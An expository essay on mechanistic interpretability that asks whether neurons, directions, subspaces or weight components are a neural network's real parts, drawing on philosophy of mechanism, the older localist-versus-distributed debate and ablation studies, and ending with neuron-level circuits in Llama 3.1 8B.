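# Neurons, directions, subspaces and weight components as the parts of a neural network's mechanisms

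## What are the candidate parts of a trained network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many simple arithmetical steps. Its designers choose a training procedure and an architecture, meaning how many units the network has and how they connect. Training on examples then sets the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on. No programmer specifies how the network should tell a dog from a wolf or complete a sentence, and in a large network nobody can read the method directly from those numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this method. As biologists often do, they explain a system by identifying its parts, describing what each part does and showing how the parts together produce the behaviour. However, they disagree about what the parts of a neural network are.

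The disagreement is strange because nothing in the network is hidden. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every number in the network exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene at any point in the computation, yet still do not understand the system. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, the variables that matter are generally not the units the architecture lists. Researchers have to posit these variables and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

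### Weights, activations and the transformer

A weight, or parameter, is a number learned in training that then stays the same for every input. An activation is the value a unit takes on a particular input. The ordered list of a layer's activations is its activation vector. A layer of 1,000 units has a vector of 1,000 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A simple network computes the next layer by multiplying this vector by a matrix of weights and then applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector at the step where the nonlinear function is applied.

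The transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, adds some structure. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer's work in two steps, leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector:

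h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

So the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything that the blocks below have written.

The attention block, Attn, consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, mixes information from those positions in these proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position alone. Apart from constant terms, it computes W₂σ(W₁h). The matrix W₁ reads the stream into a hidden layer, which is usually much wider. The nonlinear function σ acts on each hidden neuron, and W₂ writes the result back to the stream. Each neuron therefore has one row of W₁ that determines what it reads and one column of W₂ that determines what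 it writes.

### Mechanisms, decomposition and localization

Philosophers of science have a worked-out account of explanation by parts. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives a much-cited definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are things, and activities are what they do. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include neurotransmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. Organisation covers where the entities are and the order and rate of their activities. For example, the two cells must be close enough for the molecules to get across. If one draws a mechanism as A → B → C, the activities are the arrows, and a missing arrow is a gap in the explanation. A complete catalogue of what each layer of a network represents would still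 leave such gaps, because it wouldn't explain how one layer's contents give rise to the next's.

Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism in 1996 as having parts that interact according to direct causal laws, and Machamer and colleagues objected that their biological examples rarely contain such laws. Glennan and others have since adopted a thinner "minimal" definition. As given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015, revised 2024), it requires only parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for some phenomenon. How separable a part must be from the rest of the mechanism remains open. Glennan originally required that parts could, in principle, be removed and studied in another setting. A weaker standard, near-decomposability, requires that interactions inside a part be stronger than interactions between parts. The entry suggests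 that Glennan's requirement may be too strong even for some biochemistry, and several of the candidate parts of a neural network would probably not meet it.

Finding a mechanism involves decomposition, which divides a system into parts or its task into operations, and localization, which assigns an operation to the part that carries it out. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) centers on these two terms and points out that both rely on the assumption that nature is largely decomposable and hierarchical. A system could violate this assumption by performing its task without any part performing a distinct operation.

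Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study trained networks the way biologists study organisms. They object that other explanation tools, such as those that highlight which parts of an input influenced one decision, do not show how the system works as a whole and so give little help in predicting its behaviour on new inputs. Training also gives components specialised roles that no programmer planned, so researchers have to discover them.

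Kästner and Crook's main case is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues. Olah's team grouped the neurons of the first five layers by what they responded to, then traced connections backwards from the neurons that detect curves. They found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters, where a circuit is a set of units and connections that accounts for a behaviour. The team then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, following the design they thought they had found, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook call this last step recomposition and consider it a severe test. Neurons served well as parts in this case, though the two philosophers say that functional components need not be neurons.

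Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) agree in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field is looking for mechanisms in this sense. They stress that an account of the causal structure behind a behaviour is useful in practice because it also indicates where to intervene to change that behaviour. They add that a network's obvious structural parts, such as its neurons, weights and attention heads, often don't match functional roles. Researchers are therefore looking for better units.

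### Four candidates

Individual neurons are convenient candidates because they are already parts of the network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units researchers have tried, notes that one can go through a network's neurons and intervene on each without any extra apparatus. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated properties. If a neuron fires for capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, no short label describes its role.

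A direction is a unit vector in activation space. An activation vector's strength along it is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so a direction can draw on many neurons. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers can't try each in turn. They mostly find directions by sparse dictionary learning, typically with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction. Mueller and colleagues observe that the latents' coefficients come from the SAE and not from the network under study, so they may include artefacts of the fitting.

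Some properties may need more than one direction to represent them. Mueller and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and a position on a circle takes two coordinates to describe. The natural unit is then a subspace, the set of all combinations of two or more directions. Subspaces can represent more than single directions can, but they are harder to find. A researcher usually needs a definite hypothesis about how the network does its task, labelled data that isolate the property, or a great deal of computation.

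Neurons, directions and subspaces all divide up the activations, which differ from input to input. One can instead divide the weights into parameter components. Each parameter component is a vector in the space of all the network's weights, and together the components add up to the trained weights. The simplest pieces to picture are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix, called subcomponents. A subcomponent has an input direction v and an output direction u, and it turns an activation vector h into (v·h)u, which is u scaled by the strength of h along v. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, a parameter component is closer to an activity than to an entity, because it describes a transformation rather than a state.

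Attention heads and whole layers are units too, and researchers often start with them because there are so few. But a head outputs a vector of many dimensions and nearly always has several roles, so researchers usually still have to ask what parts the head itself contains.

### Two neurons, two properties

A very small example shows how neurons can be the wrong unit while nothing about the network is obscure. Suppose a network keeps track of two independent quantities, a and b, perhaps the brightness and the size of an object, and suppose two units take the values

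h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b.

When a = 5 and b = 1, the units read 6 and 4. When a = 2 and b = 4, they read 6 and −2. The first unit shows 6 both times, although both quantities have changed, so its value settles neither a nor b. The same holds for the second unit. Yet

(h₁ + h₂)/2 = a and (h₁ − h₂)/2 = b,

exactly and for every input. A later layer could do this arithmetic with weights of one half and plus or minus one half. In geometric terms, a lies along the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 and b along (1, −1)/√2, with strengths of √2·a and √2·b. The directions are at right angles, and two properties share two dimensions, so the example involves no superposition, which is the representation of more features than there are dimensions.

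Whether it matters that the two units are *neurons* depends on how the rest of the network uses them. If it uses the vector h only through a weight matrix W, we can rotate h by a matrix R and replace W with WR⁻¹ without changing anything downstream, because (WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh. The original axes are then an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This is true of the residual stream, at least if we ignore normalisation.

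If we apply a ReLU to each of the two units, the vector (6, −2) becomes (6, 0), and the sums above give 3 and 3 instead of the original a = 2 and b = 4. Applying the ReLU directly to a and b would have left them unchanged, because both are positive. The two sets of axes are therefore no longer interchangeable. Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis, and Barez and colleagues give the hidden layer of an MLP block as the standard case. (Mueller and colleagues call any coordinate of any activation vector a neuron, which blurs the distinction between privileged coordinates and others.) A privileged basis makes training more likely to align properties with neurons, but does not guarantee it.

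### Ablation, patching and steering

Information can sit in a network without the network using it, so a correlation between a candidate part and a property is weak evidence that the part does anything. Researchers therefore intervene. Ablation removes or neutralises the candidate, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces the activation with the one it had on a different input. Steering adds some multiple of a direction while the network runs, to push its behaviour one way. Mueller and colleagues put the measurement behind such tests in one formula, the indirect effect:

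IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is a measure of the output (such as the probability of a certain word), z₁ is the value the candidate z takes without intervention, and "do" means that the experimenter sets z to z₂.

The two-unit example shows why the choice of candidate affects the outcome. If a = 5 and b = 1, and we leave out the ReLU, the units have the values (6, 4). Ablating the first unit gives (0, 4), from which a later layer would compute a = 2 and b = −2. Both are wrong, so an experimenter would correctly conclude that the unit matters for both quantities, but that isn't very helpful. Ablating the direction for a means subtracting (5, 5), which leaves (1, −1). This removes a and keeps b = 1. Patching in a value of 2 for a gives (3, 1), and steering a upwards by 3 means adding (3, 3). Both interventions also leave b unchanged.

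Ablation results are harder to interpret in real networks. Ablating one attention head can lead others to compensate, so a head may play a real role even if removing it has little effect. A large effect also supports weaker conclusions than people tend to draw. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a language model refusing a harmful request. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, this shows only that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals).

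### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous in this literature. Sometimes it means something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues separate these senses using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal item that does the representing and interacts causally with other internal items. The *content* is what the vehicle represents. In the example above, the direction (1, 1)/√2 is a vehicle and brightness is its content.

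Current definitions of "feature" disagree even about the vehicle, the part of the network that does the representing. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Kästner and Crook report that the InceptionV1 team used the word for human-interpretable concepts while also thinking of features as directions. Williams and colleagues warn about sliding between the two senses in this way. Since a mechanism's parts must interact, it is best to use "feature" for the vehicle and "property" for what it represents.

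The distinction also separates findings about what a network represents from findings about which part of the network represents it. A study may show convincingly that a language model represents the sentiment of a text, but leave open whether it does so with one neuron, one direction or something more spread out. The second question is older than transformers. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues were already discussing in 1986 how a network can represent a concept across many units.

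## What did the earlier dispute over localist and distributed representation establish?

In their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart contrasted two ways a network could represent things. In a local scheme (now usually called "localist"), each thing has its own unit. In a distributed scheme, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Psychologists and neuroscientists argued for the next three decades about which scheme the brain uses, often drawing evidence from small artificial networks.

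### Three codes

The table shows three ways for six units to represent six items. Each string lists the units' states in order, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

| Item | Localist | Sparse distributed | Dense distributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 100000 | 110000 | 001111 |
| cat | 010000 | 011000 | 100111 |
| tulip | 001000 | 001100 | 110011 |
| toast | 000100 | 000110 | 111001 |
| car | 000010 | 000011 | 111100 |
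| face | 000001 | 100001 | 011110 |
| Active units per item | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Items per unit | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the localist code, unit 2 is on only for cats. In the sparse distributed code, it is on for both dogs and cats, so telling them apart requires looking at a second unit. Distributed codes can represent more items with the same number of units. Six units can represent only six items if each item has its own unit, but there are 15 ways to turn on two of the six, and 64 on-off patterns in total.

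A code is sparse if few units respond to each item, and selective if each unit responds to few items. These properties usually go together, but Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, point out that they need not. If thousands of redundant units all responded only to dogs, the code would be selective without being sparse. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), also ask whether the things a unit responds to resemble each other. They use the word "multiplex" for what interpretability researchers now call a polysemantic unit.

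Whether a code is localist or distributed also depends on the chosen set of items. Plaut and McClelland's example is a 1981 model of reading with one layer of letter units and one layer of word units. The letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit responds to many words.

### Coarse coding and tensor products

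Coarse coding is a distributed scheme in which each unit responds to a broad range of similar inputs and the ranges overlap. Suppose an object can be at any of five positions on a line, and three units respond to positions 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. The five positions then produce the patterns 100, 110, 111, 011 and 001. Together, the three units distinguish all five positions, whereas a localist code would need five units.

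Overlap also helps with new inputs. A new view of a familiar object produces a pattern close to the old ones, so most of what the network has learned about the old patterns carries over. For a similar reason, damage tends to have mild effects. *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* (Vankov and Bowers, 2017) describes a test of this by Hinton and his co-authors. Their network had 30 letter units, 20 hidden units and 30 meaning units, and it learned to pair 20 words with 20 random meanings. Removing one hidden unit usually raised the error rate slightly for several words, and did not wipe out any one word. Results like this, from what would now be called an ablation experiment, make single units look like poor candidates for parts.

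Paul Smolensky treated concepts as patterns over units, and Plaut and McClelland report that he thought it didn't matter to the theory whether individual units are interpretable. But patterns have difficulty representing structure. If a sentence is represented as the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation. The network also has to record which animal goes with which position, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

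Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper that Smolensky co-wrote, explain it in terms of fillers (the elements of a structure) and roles (their positions in it). Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product f⊗r is a table of numbers containing every coordinate of f multiplied by every coordinate of r. The whole structure is the sum of these tables:

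T = f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …

Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for cats, (1, 3) for dogs, (1, 1) for subject and (1, −1) for object, with the verb left out. Adding the two animal vectors gives (3, 4) for both sentences. With tensor products, "cats chase dogs" becomes a table with rows (3, 1) and (4, −2), and "dogs chase cats" becomes one with rows (3, −1) and (4, 2). We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row by the subject vector and halving the result. This gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is the vector for cats. Doing the same with the object vector gives (1, 3), which is dogs. This recovery, called unbinding, is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

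All four numbers in the table depend on both animals and both roles, so no unit stands for "cats" or for "subject". The representation still has parts, because everything that can fill the subject role lies in one two-dimensional subspace and everything that can fill the object role in another. In 1990 this was a theory of how a network could be built. McCoy and colleagues now report that the scheme closely fits vectors inside several large language models.

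### Grandmother cells

"Grandmother cell" is a half-joking name for a neuron that represents one familiar person or thing. In 1969 Charles Gross and colleagues reported a neuron in a macaque's temporal cortex that responded selectively to images of hands. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found neurons in the human hippocampus that responded to particular people, including one that fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

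A minority of psychologists took such findings as support for localist models. Page published a paper subtitled "a localist manifesto" in 2000, and wrote in 2016 that he withdrew nothing in it. In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers argued that the recordings make localist models biologically plausible, and Plaut and McClelland wrote their paper in reply.

Part of the disagreement was about facts. Plaut and McClelland pointed to a study in which one neuron among 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. The neuron might have responded to some aspect of the face that no other face in the set shared, or it might have responded to many faces outside the set. They also cited an estimate by Quian Quiroga's group that about two in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to a given familiar thing, which is roughly two million of the billion or so neurons there. The group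 concluded that each neuron may respond to 50 to 150 different objects. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, Quian Quiroga did not believe his neurons were grandmother cells in the original sense.

Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, answered by counting responses in a model that is localist by design. The model recognises about 30,000 written words and has a separate unit for each. The unit for DOG responds most to DOG, but it also responds above its resting level to LOG, FOG and JOG, and a typical unit responds to about 50 words. A neuron that responds to 50 things could therefore still be dedicated to one of them. Plaut and McClelland had already accepted that localist units respond partially to similar items. So the number of things a neuron responds to cannot show whether it is dedicated to one of them. One would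 also need to know whether its other responses are weaker and whether they are to similar things, which is hard to learn from a recording session with a few dozen pictures.

Later recordings have the same limitation. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analyses 721 neurons from 24 people and concludes that populations of neurons encode five visual categories in a distributed way. But the method decodes categories from many neurons together, which can work even if some of those neurons are very selective.

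The two sides also disagreed about what "represents" means. Bowers had written that what matters is whether a neuron "codes for more than one thing", not whether it responds to more than one. Plaut and McClelland objected that he never defined "codes for". Their best interpretation was that he meant knowledge, which in their framework is in the connection weights, rather than activity. In the reading model, the knowledge that T-I-M-E spells a word is entirely in the connections between one word unit and its letters. Without that unit, "time" is no longer a word in the model, even though reading it also activates several letter units. Localist knowledge can thus produce distributed activity. Interpretability researchers face the same ambiguity when they disagree about whether a network's parts are in its activations or its weights.

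Plaut and McClelland's main objection concerned what counts as the "one thing" that a localist unit represents. People can recognise a piece of toast they have never seen before, so recognising it can't depend on a neuron for that piece. The localist can instead assign a unit to a category, such as toast, rye toast or buttered rye toast, but however narrow the category, the unit will represent identically some things that a person may need to distinguish. If the localist gives every remembered piece its own unit and lets all of these units contribute to recognising the next piece, the knowledge is distributed over many units.

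Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, replies that nobody proposed neurons for unfamiliar things. On his view, single neurons code for familiar categories, so a tulip cell firing above some threshold is enough to identify a tulip. The particular look of the tulip on McClelland's table may come from the set of neurons active at all levels of the visual system. This answers the complaint that there aren't enough neurons, but it does less for the problem of distinctions, because a pattern over many neurons now separates one unfamiliar tulip from another, much as Plaut and McClelland had said. Localists also disagreed among themselves about whether a grandmother cell represents a category. A commenter on Bowers's post objected that your grandmother is a single person, not a class of things.

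Bowers wrote the post in response to a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who found monkey neurons that each tracked one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space". About 200 of these neurons together encoded a face. Bowers objected that the faces were human and unfamiliar to the monkeys, so no version of the hypothesis predicted a neuron dedicated to any one of them. His objection seems right, but the finding also suggests that a neuron can have a definite role without representing any particular face, a possibility that fits neither the localist nor the distributed slogan well.

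### Several things at once

Bowers and his colleagues also argued that a coarse code can become ambiguous when several items are active together, which they could test in artificial networks. In the coarse code above, objects at positions 1 and 4 have the patterns 100 and 011, which add up to 111. A single object at position 3 also produces 111, as do objects at 2 and 5 together, so a later layer that receives 111 doesn't have enough information to identify the objects. Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem in 1986, and it became known as the superposition catastrophe, where "superposition" means that several items are active together. Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani, in *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, still use the word for the ability to hold several separately learned concepts in mind at once, whereas in current interpretability research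 it means that a network has more features than dimensions.

A localist code avoids the problem, because turning on the dog unit and the toast unit can only mean dog and toast. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) therefore trained a recurrent network, which feeds its own earlier activations back in, to hold several words at once over the same units. The network developed localist units for letters and words, and developed more of them when it had to hold more words. For example, one of its 200 hidden units responded selectively to "cot".

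In a 2015 follow-up, Bowers and colleagues tested whether such a network could also recall words it had not been trained on. Its 30 input units represented 10 first sounds, 10 vowels and 10 endings, which combine into 1,000 possible words. It also had 200 hidden units and an output layer that matched the input. They trained the network on lists of up to nine words, drawn from a vocabulary of either 30 or 300, until it could recall half of all lists of six familiar words. This took 3 million trials for the small vocabulary and 15 million for the large one. After training on the small vocabulary, the network failed badly on lists of new words, but after training on the large one, it recalled them nearly as well as lists of familiar words.

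A small training set doesn't fully explain the failure, because the network eventually got 81% of new words right when the team trained it on the same 30 words one at a time. They think the network with the small vocabulary produced familiar words when a blend was ambiguous, which worked well except when the words were unfamiliar. With 300 words, there were too many possible blends for this to work.

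To look for localist units, the team presented all 1,000 words singly and scored every hidden unit for every letter (they call each sound a letter):

selectivity = lowest activation for a word with the letter − highest activation for a word without it

A score above zero means that the unit separates the two groups perfectly, and a score of 1 means that it is fully on for one group and fully off for the other. Training on lists from the large vocabulary produced 33 units with scores beyond 0.1 in either direction, covering 23 of the 30 letters, and units beyond 0.5 for 14 letters. The other training conditions produced essentially none. Five repetitions of all the simulations showed the same pattern. Making the single-word task harder by cutting the hidden layer to as few as 10 units produced no units above 0.5 either, so difficulty alone wasn't the cause.

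This is good evidence that requiring a network to handle several items at once can push it towards selective units. But the input layer already had one unit per letter, which probably helped make letters the natural items, and most of the 200 hidden units never became selective. The code became much more selective but only slightly sparser, with each word turning on about 14% of the hidden units, down from 20% with the small vocabulary.

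Removing a unit that was selective for a letter made the network fail on an average of 25% of words with that letter and on almost no other words. However, a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it would do. One unit for the letter "i" had a selectivity of 0.99, and removing it did no damage. Another had a selectivity of 0.42, and removing it made the network fail on every word with an "i". Removing the only selective unit for "x" also did no damage, and Bowers and colleagues suppose that the network also had a distributed code for that letter.

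Networks can also develop selective units for other reasons. Vankov and Bowers trained networks to pair random inputs with random outputs, one pair at a time, and found no localist units in any of 36 conditions. When they used photographs of faces, with several photographs of each person leading to the same output, some localist units appeared. In one example that Bowers gives, 16 of 500 hidden units were localist. Vankov and Bowers say they do not know exactly which conditions are needed.

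A localist code is also not the only way to prevent the catastrophe. Bowers and colleagues mention networks that switch rapidly between a pattern for John and a pattern for Paul, so that only one is active at any moment, which they fairly describe as avoiding the problem. Tensor products keep both patterns active and still recover each one, because the two fillers have independent roles. The coarse code fails because it has five patterns in three dimensions, so some patterns must be weighted sums of others. Spreading an item over many units therefore does not by itself cause the problem, which depends on how the patterns relate to one another.

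### Discrete states

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that if human memory stores information in this distributed way, there are no beliefs of the kind that everyday psychology assumes. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states with their own contents, one of which can cause an action while another plays no part. For example, Ann took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, and her belief that Paris is in France had nothing to do with it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge a set of statements as true or false, and trained another on the same set plus one more statement. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and the researchers could find no weights that stored the extra statement. They also couldn't tell which stored statement had caused a given judgement, because nearly the whole network contributed to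 each one.

Their argument shows that individual weights are the wrong place to look for a stored statement, but storage could still have separate parts. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of two inputs, with weights (2, 2). The input (1, 1) gives 4 and the input (1, −1) gives 0. Changing the weights to (3, 1) makes the network give 2 for (1, −1) while still giving 4 for (1, 1). Both weights have changed, and both contribute to both answers. Yet the new association is the difference between the two sets of weights, (1, −1), and subtracting it removes only that association. The separation is exact because the two inputs are at right angles and the network is linear. Whether a large trained network divides up in a similar way is an empirical question.

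Other philosophers looked for discrete states in the activations. When a network classifies inputs, the activation vectors of its hidden layer often form clusters, with the vectors for dogs in one and those for cats in another. Andy Clark (1993) used such clusters in replying to Ramsey, Stich and Garon. Nicholas Shea (2007) proposed that the clusters are the vehicles of content, because they help explain how a network can classify new examples correctly, which it does when their activation vectors fall in the right cluster. Feraz Azhar (2016) proposed polytopes, flat-sided regions of activation space. Clusters and polytopes can be discrete and causally active even if every unit takes part in every one of them.

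Williams and colleagues say that this work in many ways anticipates the current debate over whether networks represent properties by directions. Both concern what in a network carries its representations. But if clusters do not overlap, an activation vector can be in only one of them at a time, whereas it can have strengths along many directions at once. To represent a text as French, angry and about football, a network would need either three directions or a separate cluster for every such combination of properties.

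The older networks were also easier to study in one respect, because their designers chose the letters, words or faces. Bowers's team, for example, could score every hidden unit against a complete list of 30 letters. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, so researchers have to look for the properties it represents and the parts that represent them at the same time.

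## Can single neurons be the parts?

Neurons are already part of the architecture, so researchers can study them without training a second model, such as a learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a learned dictionary rebuilds activations only approximately, so part of the computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. Neurons are also where the nonlinear function acts. Without that function, a stack of MLP layers could do no more than a single matrix multiplication.

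These are good reasons to try neurons first, but they don't show that single neurons have distinct roles. The early evidence on that came from image classifiers and was contradictory.

### Units and random directions

In the early 2010s, researchers often interpreted a unit by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared units with random directions. For unit i, they found the images x with the largest values of φ(x)·eᵢ, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector and eᵢ picks out its i-th coordinate. They then replaced eᵢ with a random vector v. With both handwritten digits and photographs, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in its individual units.

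Their evidence was rows of pictures, though, and most people can find something that a row of handwritten 2s has in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a score instead. They assembled images in which people had labelled nearly 1,200 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the regions that people had labelled as, say, "lamp":

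IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this score was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit marks 100 pixels and people have labelled 100 pixels as lamp, an overlap of eight pixels is enough.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it and the network can still classify every image as before. The drop therefore came from changing the axes, and the 2013 claim looks wrong, at least for this layer. However, the method couldn't show that each unit has only one role, because the team kept only the best-scoring label when a unit passed the threshold for several concepts. A unit that detected both lamps and dogs could count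 only as a lamp detector.

### Removing units

A unit can match a concept without mattering to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selectively each unit responded to one class of images:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. The team then set each unit to zero and measured the damage to the network's performance. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units tended to do less damage. They warned that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers about how networks work.

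Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The classifier had 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing more selective units caused larger losses in the worst-affected class.

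The class-by-class result is more relevant here, because removing a part with a specific role should cause specific damage. It also illustrates a limit that Morcos and colleagues had acknowledged, that they measured selectivity only for classes. "Bed" is not a type of scene, but several types of scene contain beds. Still, no class depended on one unit alone. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

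Later studies of this kind continued to conflict. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this could be because they removed one unit at a time, since another unit may do the same job. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned its weights with that neuron present, so it can't show whether the network benefited from developing selective neurons.

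### Lipstick and wild boars

Polysemantic neurons are a more serious problem for the neuron as a unit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a hidden unit whose preferred image was a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in ResNet50, another image classifier. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds. A combination lock looks like a clock, but the tall birds have no obvious connection to either.

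Neurons in language models are often just as mixed. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that automatically written explanations predicted the activations of more than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 with correlations of at least 0.8, but failed for the vast majority. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) got better predictions by sorting the texts that activate a neuron into groups and describing each group separately, as one would expect if many neurons respond to several things.

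In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random latents from a sparse autoencoder. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average. The team also found the neuron most correlated with each latent in a random set, and the neuron and latent almost never had similar content. Many researchers took such results to mean that neurons were the wrong unit and moved to learned dictionaries.

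### A circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues reopened the question by asking whether a network uses only a few neurons for a given task. They studied the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should give "have" a higher score than "has" as the next word. The paired sentence has a singular subject, so "has" is correct. For each of the test's four sentence patterns, the team selected neurons using 300 pairs and evaluated them on 40 others.

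They measured performance by m, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the other form. To ablate a neuron, they set it to its average activation over the dataset. A circuit C then gets two grades:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the intact model's result, m(∅) is the result with every candidate unit ablated, m(C) is the result with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(C̄) is the result with only the circuit ablated. Suppose the intact model scores 5 and the fully ablated one scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the model scores 1.2 without the circuit, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness is better.

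Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after the down-projection (the matrix W₂, which writes to the residual stream). These coordinates are not neurons in the strict sense. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. This makes sense, because the hidden activations have a privileged basis and the outputs don't.

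SAEs still did somewhat better at this point. The remaining gap came from the method for choosing neurons. Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so researchers estimate each one's importance from gradients, meaning how much m would change if the activation changed slightly. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient as a neuron's activation moves from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, then multiplies that average by the total change in activation. The team replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the given input and needs only one gradient calculation.

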